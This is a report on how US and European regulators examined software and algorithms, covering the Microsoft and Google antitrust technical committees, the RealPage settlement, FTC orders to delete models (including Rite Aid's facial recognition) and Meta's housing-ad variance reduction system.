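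CARB's treatment of Volkswagen's 3.0-litre engines comes close to an experiment on legal pressure. In the first months of 2015, CARB withheld a certificate, asked the right question and accepted Volkswagen's lie within a day. By November it had its own screening results, and Volkswagen's denial lasted less than three weeks. The threat to the company's sales was real both times, but CARB could tell whether the answer was true only the second time, because engineers in its own laboratory had spent a year comparing Volkswagen's explanations with their measurements. If consultants had done the same work under a protective order, as in *Bookout*, CARB could not have used it to screen the next manufacturer.

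## What have antitrust cases taught governments about software and algorithms?

CARB could check Volkswagen's answers because it had its own laboratory. Antitrust authorities have nothing similar for software, so in two cases US courts made the defendant pay for a technical committee of experts who work alongside the company for years. The first committee began examining Microsoft in the early 2000s, and the second began work on Google's search engine in 2026. A third case, against the rent-pricing company RealPage, led to a proposed settlement that would use a monitor instead.

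### Microsoft's missing documentation

In 2001 a federal appeals court held that Microsoft had illegally protected its monopoly in PC operating systems, but threw out an order to split up the company. The Justice Department and some of the states that had sued then settled. Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly entered the settlement as a final judgment in November 2002, along with a similar judgment for the states that had not settled.

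Part of the Microsoft judgment concerned communications protocols, the rules computers follow to exchange messages. An office PC running Windows uses them to log in to a server, open a shared file or send a document to a printer. If a rival's server does not follow Microsoft's protocols exactly, it works badly with those PCs. Microsoft therefore had to license the protocols to competitors, and so had to explain them in writing.

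The plaintiffs and Microsoft each chose one member of the technical committee, those two chose a third, and the court appointed all three. The members had to be experts in software design and programming. Microsoft paid for them and for any staff they reasonably needed. According to *Designing the Technical Committee for the United States v. Google Search Antitrust*, a blueprint from the Knight-Georgetown Institute (Arnao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the committee had offices near Microsoft's own, interviewed Microsoft employees and regularly read the company's source code. It installed monitoring software in data centers and built tools to test Windows Vista and Internet Explorer 7 before their release. By 2006 the members and their staff numbered 40.

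They found that Microsoft had never systematically documented the protocols. Engineers who understood them had left, and the remaining records did not fill the gaps. Most of what a competitor needed was not written down, so a subpoena for the documentation could not have produced it, and someone had to work it out from the software.

In 2005 Microsoft began a project called Troika, which it expected to take nine months, to compare its documentation with real traffic between PCs and servers. Programs called parsers checked whether each message had the form that the documents described, so a mismatch pointed to a mistake or a gap in the documentation. Microsoft later admitted to the judge that it had badly underestimated the "complexity, cost, and duration" of the project and overestimated what existing technology could do. The committee began supervising the project.

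The committee also kept a list of faults in the documentation, which eventually grew to thousands. It gave Microsoft seven days to deal with a high-priority fault and 17 days for a medium one, and hundreds of outstanding items were soon closed. It sometimes wrote the missing text itself, and Microsoft adopted some of it unchanged. Microsoft's documentation program grew from 10 employees to 800 by late 2008, partly because European regulators were demanding similar information.

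The judgment was due to expire in November 2007. In 2006, with the documentation still unfit for use, Microsoft agreed to extend the protocol terms by two years. In January 2008 Judge Kollar-Kotelly extended most of the remaining terms to match. She reasoned that the judgment's provisions were meant to work together, and that competitors had not had their full benefit while the documentation was incomplete. She stressed that the extension was not a punishment. A later agreement extended the oversight until May 2011, more than eight years after the judgment.

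Arnao and colleagues regard the committee as a success, but some of their evidence comes from people with a stake in it. They rely heavily on a 2021 article by Jay Himes, Jason Nieh and Ron Schnell, who had all worked on enforcing the judgment, and the blueprint's contributors include employees of DuckDuckGo and adMarketplace, which compete with Google. These interests matter little for the technical findings, since Microsoft's own court filings confirm the worst of them, but they are more of a concern for the claim that the remedy helped competition. By the time the documents were reliable, much of the competition in computing had moved to phones and the web.

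### The European trustee

In 2004 the European Commission ordered Microsoft to give makers of rival servers the information they needed to make their products work with Windows. In 2005 it appointed a monitoring trustee, the British computer scientist Neil Barrett, from a list that Microsoft had supplied. Barrett concluded that programmers could not build working software from Microsoft's documents. The Commission used this assessment when it fined the company €280.5 million in 2006.

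In September 2007, however, the EU's Court of First Instance annulled the part of the decision that created the trustee, while upholding most of the rest. It held that the Commission could not give its investigative powers to an outsider or make Microsoft pay for the trustee. The Commission later relied on technical consultants hired as needed.

The European approach still produced a practical result. In December 2007 the developers of Samba, free software that lets other servers work with Windows PCs, obtained the documentation for a single payment of €10,000. The Commission's fines probably gave Microsoft more reason to hurry than the American committee could, but the committee was better placed to find problems in the documents and help fix them.

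### What the Google trial revealed about ranking

The Justice Department and a group of states sued Google in October 2020 over contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and in browsers. The plaintiffs argued that the contracts kept rivals small, and that a small search engine stays worse because it has fewer users to learn from. To prove this, they had to show how Google learns from its users.

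The 2023 trial revealed in unusual detail how Google ranks search results. A search engine first retrieves pages that might match a query and then ranks them. Navboost, one of Google's ranking systems, keeps a 13-month record of what users clicked after each query. If most people who search for a phrase skip the first result and choose the third, that is evidence that the third page answers the question better. A related system, Glue, does something similar for other items on the results page, such as maps and videos. An internal presentation shown at trial stated that Google did not really understand documents and instead watched how people reacted to them.

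In his *Memorandum Opinion* (2024) for the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Judge Amit Mehta found that Google received nine times as many queries a day as all its rivals combined, and 19 times as many on mobile devices. Microsoft's Bing would need more than 17 years to collect the data that Google gets in 13 months. The gap is greatest for rare queries, and a search engine has no clicks to learn from if it has never seen a query. In a comparison of 3.7 million distinct queries, 93 percent appeared only on Google and 4.8 percent only on Bing.

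Google replied that extra data brings diminishing returns and that newer language models rely on it less. The record gives this some support. RankEmbed, one of the newer models, matches queries and pages by meaning, even when they share few words. It produced better results than earlier ranking models with about a hundredth of the data. But Google trained it on 70 days of search logs, together with scores from human raters, and it was particularly helpful with rare queries. Mehta concluded that user data remained valuable.

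The FTC had heard part of this a decade earlier, when it investigated Google. Udi Manber, a former head of search quality at the company, testified that clicks affected the ranking and that a result most users preferred would move up. The agency closed its search investigation in January 2013 without suing. The public learned of the testimony only in 2015, after the FTC accidentally released part of an internal staff report to the *Wall Street Journal*. Meanwhile, Google's representatives kept telling website owners that clicks did not directly affect their ranking.

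Much of the later evidence nearly stayed private too. In the first weeks of the trial, Mehta often closed the courtroom to protect business secrets, and the Justice Department took exhibits off its website after Google objected. Many more documents became public after *The New York Times* and other news organizations pressed for access.

### From the trial record to the remedy

The evidence about clicks determined what data Google had to share. Mehta chose the remedies in the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), issued that September. He refused to ban all payments for default placement or make Google sell its Chrome browser, but he accepted that rivals needed some of the data they had been unable to collect.

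The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025), entered on December 5, names Google's internal systems Glue and RankEmbed and requires Google to share the user data behind them. Google must provide this data at marginal cost to "qualified competitors", companies that meet security standards and show a plan to compete. The Glue data includes what people searched for, which results they saw and what they did next. Google must also provide facts about the pages in its index, such as when it last visited each one and how likely each is to be spam. It does not have to share its algorithms, ranking signals or finished language models.

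The Microsoft judgment had no comparable detail. According to Arnao and colleagues, the court knew far less than the company about how Windows worked, so it had to write general requirements, and the committee had to decide what they meant. In the Google case, the plaintiffs learned enough before judgment to name the datasets they wanted.

Although the judgment names the data Google must share, that data may not be useful. Sharma (2026), in *Search Remedies in Google Antitrust Case Can Work Even if Company Stays on Top*, points out that the remedies supply only a small part of what a search engine needs, and that old data will be of little help. Sharma's research received funding from a Google competitor, but the judgment itself leaves open how current the data will be. Google must release the user data at least twice, and the court will decide how often after consulting the technical committee.

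### The Google committee

Google's committee has five members. The Justice Department chose Tammy Savage, a former Microsoft executive, who chairs the committee. A group of states led by Colorado chose Gerry Campbell, formerly of AOL, and Google chose John Abowd, a Cornell economist. These three then picked Dirk Bergemann, a Yale professor who studies auctions and markets for data, and CJ Saretto, chief technology officer of the legal services company Axiom. Mehta approved the last two in May 2026, according to Courthouse News' *Judge approves final members to committee crafting remedies to Google search monopoly*.

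A defendant's nominee can bring expertise the job needs, as Abowd does. As chief scientist of the US Census Bureau, he led its adoption of differential privacy, a mathematical method of protecting individuals by adding random noise to statistics. The committee has to advise on a closely related problem. Search logs can identify the people who typed the queries, but too much protection would make the data worthless to a competitor.

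The committee's formal powers match or exceed those of its predecessor. It can demand source code, algorithms, documents and data, inspect systems and facilities, and interview staff. Google pays for the committee's employees and consultants, subject to the plaintiffs' approval. Courthouse News reported that Mehta has called the committee an "instrument" for helping the Justice Department enforce the remedies. The committee advises on who may receive data, how to protect privacy and how to measure compliance, but the plaintiffs and the court make the main decisions.

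Arnao and colleagues argue that the committee should test Google's systems itself rather than wait for complaints. They recommend a report from Google's compliance officer every 60 or 90 days and tests of each data-sharing mechanism before it goes live. They also want the committee to specify in advance what Google must record, because large technology companies often respond to awkward requests by claiming not to keep the data.

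Governments' best evidence comes from Europe. After the European Commission ruled against Google over Android, the company offered users a choice of search engines but made rivals bid for places on the list. Because winners paid for each installation, the auction favoured search engines that made the most money per user, and little-known ones won many of the places. Google changed the design two years later. Anyone who checked only that Google offered the required choice would have missed the flaw in the auction.

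### A slow start

The committee spent its first months on contracts and office administration. Its first three members were appointed on January 21, 2026. In February the two sides were arguing over how much members should work and earn, according to the trade publication PYMNTS. The members did not begin work in earnest until March 30, after long contract negotiations.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Plaintiffs' First Status Report on Google's Compliance with the Final Judgment* (2026) says that by May 4 the technical committee had set up a company, hired a controller and a head of human resources, and begun looking for other staff. Google had at least partly answered the committee's first demand for documents within four days. But a month after the committee asked to interview someone about Google's security standards, Google had still not given it a name. The agreement that would govern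 access to source code and algorithms was also unsigned. Google had sent its first draft on April 14, and the plaintiffs were still reviewing it. The committee had broad powers, but without that agreement it could not yet examine the source code and algorithms, which would teach it the most about ranking.

Mehta had expected the setup to take a year of the judgment's six-year term. The plaintiffs estimated that competitors would start receiving data in late fall 2026 or early winter 2027 at the earliest. In May, Mehta refused to pause the remedies during Google's appeal, because they were still months from taking effect and so could not yet cause Google irreparable harm. But he ordered the Justice Department to give 45 days' notice before any competitor gets access, so that Google can ask again for a pause.

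### Who may see what competitors tell the committee?

Competitors are an important source of information for the committee. A company that uses Google's data will notice a missing field or a slow connection before an outside inspector does. But to explain why the problem matters, the company may have to reveal what it plans to build. Steve Fischer, an executive at DuckDuckGo, warned the court that business plans could reach Google.

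Google asked for all the third-party information that the committee had "considered" in making a recommendation. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report* of May 20, 2026, it argued that without this information it could not challenge decisions about its own property and would be denied due process. The plaintiffs offered only the information the committee relied on for the important parts of its recommendation, without duplicates. They reported that some companies already worried that Google would find out they had spoken to the committee at all.

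Mehta largely sided with the plaintiffs on May 29. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Order* (2026), he reasoned that automatic access would discourage companies from speaking freely. Google had cited no authority for keeping a defendant's full discovery rights after it loses the case. It would still see each recommendation and the reasons for it, and could ask for more. Colorado and its allies wanted to withhold competitors' business plans even from Google's outside lawyers, but Mehta allowed access where Google believes in good faith that it needs a plan to assess an applicant. The court will settle any dispute. If Google seeks wider access to a company's information and the company does not reply, Google gets that access.

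This makes the committee quite different from an expert in ordinary litigation, whose sources the other side can usually examine. The committee can learn more this way, but Google has less chance to correct the committee's mistakes. Google did better on another point in June, when Mehta said it deserved more information about the committee itself, according to the MLex journalist May (2026) in *US judge in Google search antitrust case wary of technical committee*.

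### Testimony, indemnity and later jobs

The committee also had to persuade skilled people to work for it. Its members could not be forced to testify about their work, but the judgment did not clearly protect their staff in the same way. By August the two sides had agreed to propose that protection for staff, with an exception for willful misconduct. They had not agreed on who would cover the costs if a member or employee was sued over the committee's work. The committee's lawyer sent both sides a proposal on August 13, and they asked the court for two more weeks to consider it.

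Rules on later employment may be a greater obstacle. Members and staff may not work for Google or its competitors while they serve or for a year afterwards, unless the court approves. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Joint Status Report* (2026) of August 14 proposed a list of companies that count as competitors, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft, DeepSeek and Perplexity. Because the judgment covers generative AI as well as search, the list includes many of the companies most likely to hire experts in either field. The restriction protects Google's secrets and keeps members from favouring a future employer. But an engineer who joins the committee gives up a year of the best-paid work in the field, so the government can recruit only those willing to do that.

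### The appeals

Google and the plaintiffs have both appealed. Google argues that it won its users by offering a better product and that such competition never breaks antitrust law (MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). The plaintiffs want the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but reverse Mehta's decision to let Google keep paying for default placement (MediaPost, *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court*, 2026).

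The D.C. Circuit had not scheduled oral argument when the U.S. Department of Justice filed its *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026) on October 21. Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reported that both sides had asked for a date as early as December 9. In the trial court, Google has accused the enforcers of seeking measures that go beyond Judge Mehta's remedies. If Google wins its appeal outright, the committee could close before it has learned much, though the trial record would remain available because it is already public.

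### RealPage and the price of rent

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In October 2022 the news organization ProPublica published an investigation of the software's effects on rents, and in August 2024 the Justice Department and eight states sued the company. They alleged that landlords who should have competed for tenants were instead giving private information to the same pricing system.

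According to the complaint, the system worked as follows. Landlords gave RealPage data on their leases, including the rents tenants actually paid, which are often lower than the advertised ones. RealPage pooled the data across landlords and used it to train models that predicted how renters would respond to a price. To price a particular apartment, the software also used the rents nearby competitors were charging. It produced a new recommendation each day. Landlords could set it to accept recommendations automatically, and RealPage's advisers encouraged them to follow the rest.

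The Department argued that sharing the data and relying on the same software in themselves weakened competition, so it did not need to show that landlords had met to fix prices. RealPage replied that landlords were free to reject a recommendation and that the software sometimes told them to lower the rent. Both claims could be true without answering the complaint, since a lowered recommendation can still be higher than it would have been without the competitors' data. Determining the data's effect would require running the model with and without the data, or comparing similar buildings that did and did not use the software.

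On November 24, 2025, the Department proposed a consent judgment that set separate rules for the two uses of data. The software could no longer use competitors' private data when recommending a rent. RealPage could still train its models on such data if it was at least 12 months old and did not come from active leases, but the models could not use it to work out price differences between areas smaller than a state. RealPage would also have to remove or redesign features that limited price cuts or aligned competitors' prices, stop collecting private information through market surveys, and accept a court-appointed monitor.

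These terms show that the government had learned a good deal about the product. They distinguish the data a model is trained on from the data it receives when it sets a price, which a simple ban on sharing data would not have done. The age limit applies to the training data. A model trained on last year's leases can still learn that renters prefer balconies, but it learns much less about what the building across the street is charging now.

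RealPage admitted no wrongdoing and agreed to no fine. Its lawyer presented the settlement as approval of changes that the company had already made or planned. The Tunney Act of 1974 required the Department to publish the proposal, explain it and take public comments for 60 days. The judgment could become final only if the court then found it in the public interest.

### Comparing the three cases

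RealPage was by far the fastest case. The Department reached a proposed settlement 15 months after it sued, but took more than four years to get a final judgment against Microsoft and more than five against Google. Because the RealPage case settled so early, no judge heard evidence about how much the software raised rents. The public has the government's allegations and a list of rules, but no judicial findings like Mehta's on clicks. Speed also matters because products change. A settlement that limits the data a model may use can apply to next year's model. Microsoft's competitors waited so long for documents that the market had changed by the time they could rely on them.

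The Microsoft committee had the deepest access. It spent years comparing the company's documents with its code, its staff's explanations and the messages its software sent, and learned things that nobody at the company could have told it. The plaintiffs against Google learned a great deal from discovery and testimony, but mostly about matters that the company's engineers already understood. Developers of frontier AI often cannot explain why a model behaves as it does, so the Microsoft committee is probably the better precedent for studying these models, though it learned more slowly.

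In both committee cases, most of the lasting expertise lay outside the government. The Microsoft committee had 40 people while the company was building a documentation staff of hundreds. Some of the states also had their own technical expert, Craig Hunt, who worked closely with the committee. Google's committee is hiring its own staff through a separate company. In RealPage, by contrast, the Department's investigators had to understand the software well enough to write rules for it, though a monitor would check whether the company followed them. Members of both committees have had to work under strict confidentiality, and Google's may not speak publicly about their work. Other regulators cannot ask Google's committee what it found in the code, though they can read Mehta's opinions.

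## What have consumer-protection and discrimination cases revealed about algorithms?

Few consumer-protection cases produce a trial record like Google's. The FTC usually negotiates a settlement and then publishes it with its complaint, so the complaint becomes the main public account of how the system worked. The complaint draws on company documents that outsiders have never seen, but it gives only the agency's side, and no judge has tested its claims.

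In four cases between 2019 and 2023, the FTC obtained orders that required companies to destroy algorithms as well as data. It looked closely at how often the software was wrong only in the case against the drugstore chain Rite Aid. The other three cases, against Cambridge Analytica, Everalbum and WW, concerned data that the companies had collected or kept unlawfully.

### Tracing data into a model

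Cambridge Analytica was a British political consultancy that wanted to predict the personalities of American voters. According to the FTC's complaint of July 2019, a researcher named Aleksandr Kogan paid Facebook users to take a personality survey in an app. Users were told that the app would not collect their names or other identifying information, but it collected their Facebook user IDs and the pages they had "liked", along with data on 50 to 65 million of their friends. About a quarter of a million Americans took the survey, and their answers were used to train a model to predict personality traits from likes. The model could then score the friends, who had not taken the survey.

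The FTC seems to have started from press reports. In March 2018, several newspapers published the account of Christopher Wylie, a former employee of Cambridge Analytica, and the agency began investigating Facebook that month. Kogan and Cambridge Analytica's former chief executive settled. Cambridge Analytica, which had filed for bankruptcy, did not contest the complaint. The FTC ordered it to delete the data and any algorithms or equations derived from it.

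British officials learned more about whether the model worked. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, had searched the company's London offices and seized its servers and documents. In October 2020 it told Parliament that the methods were mostly well known, and that the predictions were probably much less accurate for new people than for those in the training data. Some people inside the company had also doubted the predictions. The FTC didn't need this evidence, because deceiving the survey takers was unlawful whether or not the scores were accurate.

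Everalbum made a photo storage app called Ever, which from 2017 could group pictures by the faces in them. In January 2021 the FTC alleged that the company turned this feature on by default and that for a long time most users could not turn it off. Everalbum also extracted millions of faces from users' photos, combined them with public datasets and used them to develop facial recognition for business customers. NBC News had reported on that business in 2019, but the FTC described four separate training datasets, a detail that probably came from the company's own records. The FTC's order required Everalbum to delete photos from closed accounts, facial data it had created without consent, and any models it had developed with users' photos.

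WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, offered a diet app called Kurbo to children as young as eight. US law requires a parent's consent before a company collects personal information online from a child under 13. In March 2022 the FTC, acting through the Justice Department, alleged that Kurbo's sign-up process let children avoid this rule by claiming to be older. Hundreds of users later changed their birth dates to show they were under 13, and kept their access. The FTC almost certainly found this in Kurbo's account records. WW paid $1.5 million and had to delete the children's data and any algorithms it had developed with that data. The complaint contains almost nothing about what those algorithms did.

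All three cases depended on how a company obtained or handled its data. The FTC had to trace the data to the model, but it did not need to find out how well the model worked.

### Rite Aid's false matches

Rite Aid used facial recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of crimes. As the FTC described the system in December 2023, employees uploaded pictures of suspects to a watchlist, often security camera stills or photos from the employees' phones. Security staff had instructions to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and the list grew to tens of thousands of people. When the software matched a customer to a picture, it alerted employees on their phones. Most watchlist entries carried an instruction to approach the person, ask them to leave and call the police if they refused.

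During one five-day period, the system produced more than 900 alerts for a single picture, in more than 130 stores from New York to Seattle. In May 2020, employees in the Bronx uploaded another picture, which set off over 1,000 alerts in the next few months. Ninety-nine percent of these alerts came from the Los Angeles area, and four put the same person in both New York and California stores within 24 hours. The picture accounted for nearly 5 percent of all the system's alerts in that period, which implies a total of a little over 20,000.

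Investigators could find these errors without understanding the matching software. They needed only a log of alerts with times and places, because one person could not plausibly visit 130 stores across the country in five days. But this method finds only obviously implausible matches. If the software mistook one Bronx customer for another, the log would look normal unless an employee recorded the mistake. EPIC's *FTC Targets Rite Aid’s Discriminatory Use of Facial Recognition, Imposes 5-Year Moratorium* quotes the FTC's statement that employees had recorded thousands of false matches. But Rite Aid did not keep accurate records of what happened after alerts, so nobody can calculate the overall error rate.

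Manatt's *FTC Bans Rite Aid From Using AI Facial Recognition* reports that an employee stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match. In another incident, the software matched a Black woman to a picture that employees had labelled as a white woman with blonde hair. Employees called the police and asked the woman to leave before they noticed the mistake.

The FTC also alleged that false matches were more likely in stores in areas where the largest group of residents was Black or Asian than in areas where it was White. This suggests that the software made more mistakes with Black and Asian faces but does not prove it, because the comparison is between stores rather than customers. Worse pictures or lighting in those stores could also have caused more false matches.

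Much of the complaint concerned tests that Rite Aid had not done. It never asked its first supplier whether anyone had tested the software's accuracy, although the supplier expressly refused to vouch for it or accept responsibility for false identifications. Rite Aid knew about the false matches when it hired a second supplier, but again it did not ask for test results. After one supplier warned that an enrollment was useless without a good photo, Rite Aid set standards for picture quality, but its staff regularly ignored them. Rite Aid also required employees to report bad matches in the second system but did not check that they did.

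These failures made the case much easier to bring. The FTC had to show that Rite Aid told employees to act on the alerts without a reasonable basis for trusting them, and the agency could do that from contracts, training materials and the lack of any test results. It did not have to establish how accurate the software was.

Reuters exposed the program in July 2020. Rite Aid said it had stopped using the technology before the FTC began to investigate, according to VentureBeat's *FTC bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition surveillance for five years*, so the agency had to reconstruct a system that was no longer running. The FTC also accused Rite Aid of violating a 2010 data security order that required it to supervise suppliers that handled personal information. Rite Aid settled but said it fundamentally disagreed with the facial recognition allegations, according to Morse's *Rite Aid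 settles FTC complaint on use of AI recognition technology*.

The settlement banned Rite Aid from using facial recognition for security or surveillance for five years. The company had to delete the pictures and any models or algorithms derived from them, and tell third parties to do the same. It would have to prove that any other automatic biometric security system was accurate before using it, and keep testing it afterwards. Those tests could have given the FTC the error rates it lacked, but Rite Aid closed its last stores in 2025, before the ban expired.

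### Deleting the model

If a company had to delete only the data it obtained unlawfully, it would keep most of the benefit, because a trained model retains the patterns it learned even after the original files are gone. Rebecca Slaughter, then an FTC commissioner, argued in 2021 that companies should not profit from such data or from algorithms they developed with it. Her argument is especially strong at the FTC, which usually cannot fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive practice; Everalbum, for example, paid nothing. The loss from deleting a model tends to grow with the model's value, so developers who might face deletion have good reason to check where their data came from.

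The size of the penalty is unpredictable, though. Everalbum, by then renamed Paravision, said it had already released a new model that used none of the Ever photos. Cambridge Analytica had gone out of business. Another company might lose an expensive model because of a small fraction of its training data.

Deletion is also hard to verify. A company can copy a model, adapt it for another product or use its output to train a successor. An agency that does not understand how the company's models are related has to take the company's word that nothing remains.

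The Rite Aid case is the clearest example of what a regulator can lose through deletion. Poor pictures and weak software could each have caused the false matches. An engineer could separate the two causes by running the same pictures through better software, or better pictures through the same software. The first comparison requires the original pictures, so finding the cause depends on whether the FTC kept copies. British officials could still assess Cambridge Analytica's predictions in 2020 because they had seized the material two years earlier.

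If an agency kept a complete copy, the government would also hold faces or children's records that it would otherwise have made the company destroy. The agency could avoid most of this problem by keeping a technical record instead. Before deletion, it could have the company run the model on an agreed set of tests, then keep the results with descriptions of the training data and the model's earlier versions. Investigators could not use this record to answer questions that nobody thought of before the deletion, but the company would still lose the model, so the deterrent would remain. FTC orders commonly let a company keep material that a government agency has requested, which would give the agency time to have the tests run.

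### How Meta's housing ads are delivered

In 2022 the Justice Department took the opposite approach with Meta, the owner of Facebook, by leaving the system running and requiring the company to measure it. The case began in August 2018 at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), which investigated the company and then accused it of breaking the Fair Housing Act. The Justice Department filed its complaint and the *Settlement Agreement* (2022) in court on the same day, June 21, 2022. Meta denied liability and paid a penalty of $115,054, the maximum under the act.

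An advertiser on Facebook chooses who is eligible to see an ad, but Meta's algorithms determine which of those people see it. The Justice Department alleged that the algorithms skewed the audience for housing ads by sex and race, partly because they used information about those characteristics to predict who would find an ad relevant. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) credits journalists, civil rights auditors and academics with helping to establish the problem. The academics had run pairs of ads with the same targeting and compared who saw them, which separates the effects of the platform's choices from those of the advertiser's.

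Each time Meta has space to show someone an ad, it holds an automatic auction. The ad with the highest total value wins:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + ad quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that a person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click on an ad. If the model predicts that women are more likely to click on a particular ad, women will see it more often, even if the advertiser wanted to reach everyone.

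The settlement required Meta to build a variance reduction system to counter this. The system first estimates the mix of people who could have seen the ad. It weights each eligible person by the number of ads of any kind that they saw on Meta's platforms in the past 30 days, so a heavy user counts for more than an occasional one. Once the ad is running, the system repeatedly measures who has seen it and calculates the gap, which the settlement calls variance:

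variance = ½ Σ<sub>*g*</sub> |*E*<sub>*g*</sub> − *D*<sub>*g*</sub>|

Here *E*<sub>*g*</sub> is group *g*'s share of the eligible audience, weighted in this way, and *D*<sub>*g*</sub> is its share of impressions, the times the ad has appeared. Suppose men make up 60 percent of the eligible audience but receive 48 percent of the impressions. Women then make up 40 percent of the audience and receive 52 percent of the impressions. The two differences of 12 points add up to 24, and half of that gives a variance of 12 percent. This is the share of impressions that would have to move from women to men to close the gap.

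If the gap is too large, the system multiplies the ad's bid for some potential viewers to make it more or less likely to win. A machine learning model chooses the direction of each adjustment using the latest measurement of the gap and a numerical summary of the viewer. It does not receive the viewer's sex or race. To measure the gap, Meta takes users' sex from their profiles and estimates their race from their surname and where they live. The measurements use differential privacy, the method that Abowd brought to the Census Bureau.

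### Targets and an outside reviewer

When Meta signed the settlement, nobody knew how far the new system could reduce the gaps. The company therefore had to meet the Justice Department every month until December 2022 to discuss what it had built, tested and planned. If they did not agree on targets, the settlement would lapse at the end of the year and the government could resume its lawsuit. The meetings let officials see the system while its design could still change, which few settlements allow.

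The targets rose in three stages during 2023. Among housing ads with more than 1,000 impressions, for example, Meta had to keep the gap between the sexes to 10 percent or less in 82.6 percent of ads by April, 87.2 percent by August and 91.7 percent by December. The final targets applied until the settlement expired.

Guidehouse, an outside consulting firm, checked Meta's figures every four months. Meta proposed the firm and paid it, with the government's consent. According to Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), Meta exceeded all eight targets between May and August 2024. The table gives the percentage of housing ads that stayed within each limit.

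| Largest permitted gap | Target, 300 or more impressions | Result | Target, more than 1,000 impressions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex, 10% | 90.2% | 93.7% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, 5% | 78.3% | 86.3% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, 10% | 80.1% | 83.8% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, 5% | 56.8% | 64.0% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Guidehouse recalculated these percentages and got the same results as Meta. But it started from totals that Meta had compiled for each ad, so the match shows only that Meta did the arithmetic correctly. Guidehouse could not see which users had seen which ads. To check the earlier steps, it invented 10 million users and 10,000 housing ads. Guidehouse had Meta run this data through Meta's sampling process and method for estimating race, then compared the output with its own calculations.

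This exercise was more useful than the recalculation. It showed, for example, that the results depended on how confident Meta had to be before assigning someone to a racial group. Guidehouse considered Meta's threshold of 50 percent reasonable. It also found that the calculations left out some impressions, such as those where Meta did not know the user's sex or location, but too few to change the verdict. These tests could reveal a fault in Meta's method, but not whether the real totals were accurate.

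The settlement let Guidehouse request any further information it thought necessary to verify the targets, and a court would settle disputes. Guidehouse had to give the government the information it received on request. The confidentiality terms made an exception for the government, so officials had a right to data that a typical protective order would have restricted to use in one lawsuit.

### Testing the system from outside

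Imana and colleagues tested the system without Meta's help. They ran 36 pairs of ads, each with a budget of $20 for 24 hours. The ads in a pair were identical except that the researchers declared one a housing ad, which switched on the variance reduction system. To avoid breaking Meta's rules, they advertised things other than housing, including a hair product, golf and university courses.

The system succeeded by the settlement's measure. In all 18 comparisons by race, the gap exceeded 10 percent without it and fell below 10 percent with it. The researchers did not have Meta's baseline, so they estimated it by averaging the ads that ran with the system on, which probably makes those ads look somewhat closer to the baseline than they were. The raw figures still show a clear effect. For the hair product, the share of Black viewers was 60 to 65 percent without the system and 43 to 44 percent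 with it.

But when the system was on, the ads reached 9.82 percent fewer people on average, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12.02 percent. In four of six comparisons for the hair product, both groups saw the ad less. Guidehouse could not have found this, because Meta gave it no information on cost and the settlement set no target for the number of people an ad reached. Imana and colleagues also tried dividing an ad's budget between demographic groups, which reached more people in every group at a lower cost than Meta's system did.

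The researchers found further weaknesses in the targets. If 100 men each see an ad once and one woman sees it 100 times, the ad has equal impressions for each sex, so it would pass if the eligible audience were evenly split between men and women. The targets also count small and large campaigns equally. Using data on political ads, the researchers calculated that Meta could exempt the largest 19 percent of campaigns, which accounted for almost 79 percent of impressions, and still meet the target of 81 percent for race. They had no evidence that Meta did this, but recommended that the reviewer check.

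Meta has also applied the system to job and credit ads, which the settlement did not cover. When the researchers labeled the hair product ad as a job or credit ad, 55 to 60 percent of its viewers were Black, close to the result without the system. They tested only one ad with three audiences, but the difference was consistent. It suggests that the legal targets, rather than the technology alone, produced the improvement in housing ads.

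The government's right to these measurements ended with the settlement on June 27, 2026. The Justice Department's web page on the case, last updated in January 2025, lists five reviewer reports. A month before the settlement ended, *Into the Unknown* (2026) described the system as still adjusting housing, job and credit ads, but the settlement no longer requires Meta to run it or report the results.

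### What investigators lacked

Meta could measure its own system closely, but investigators of other algorithms have often had much less information. Chien, Zink and Chen (2025), in *Bridging Research Gaps Between Academic Research and Legal Investigations of Algorithmic Discrimination*, examined 15 US civil enforcement actions to find out what information was missing. They searched two legal databases, Westlaw and Lexis, for cases linking algorithms with discrimination or bias, and reviewed 88 results, some of them duplicates. They added cases from wider searches, including a detailed search of FTC actions from 2015 to 2025. They kept cases about real systems with well-supported claims of discrimination against a legally protected group. They counted private lawsuits and complaints to regulators as enforcement actions, along with government actions.

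Chien and colleagues acknowledge that the 15 cases are not a complete list, because US court and agency records are scattered and many are not public. They also worked from published documents about investigations that were often confidential. Their study is therefore better evidence of the kinds of obstacles investigators meet than of how common each one is.

Companies often gave investigators incomplete or inconsistent information, either because they kept poor records or because they chose to withhold it. Many did not know the race of the people their systems assessed. When the insurer Allstate settled a case over its use of credit scores in 2007, it could not notify the customers who might be affected because it had never recorded their race. Investigators can estimate race from names and addresses, as Meta does, but errors in those estimates carry over into any measure of discrimination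 based on them.

Bias is also hard to trace when one scoring system uses another's output. SafeRent sold landlords a tenant-screening score based partly on credit scores. Tenants argued that this disadvantaged Black and Hispanic applicants with housing vouchers, even though the vouchers guaranteed rent payments. SafeRent settled for about $2.28 million in 2024 and agreed to change its scoring. To measure such an effect properly, an investigator would have to separate the bias in the credit score from any bias the tenant score added, and Chien and colleagues found no established method for doing so.

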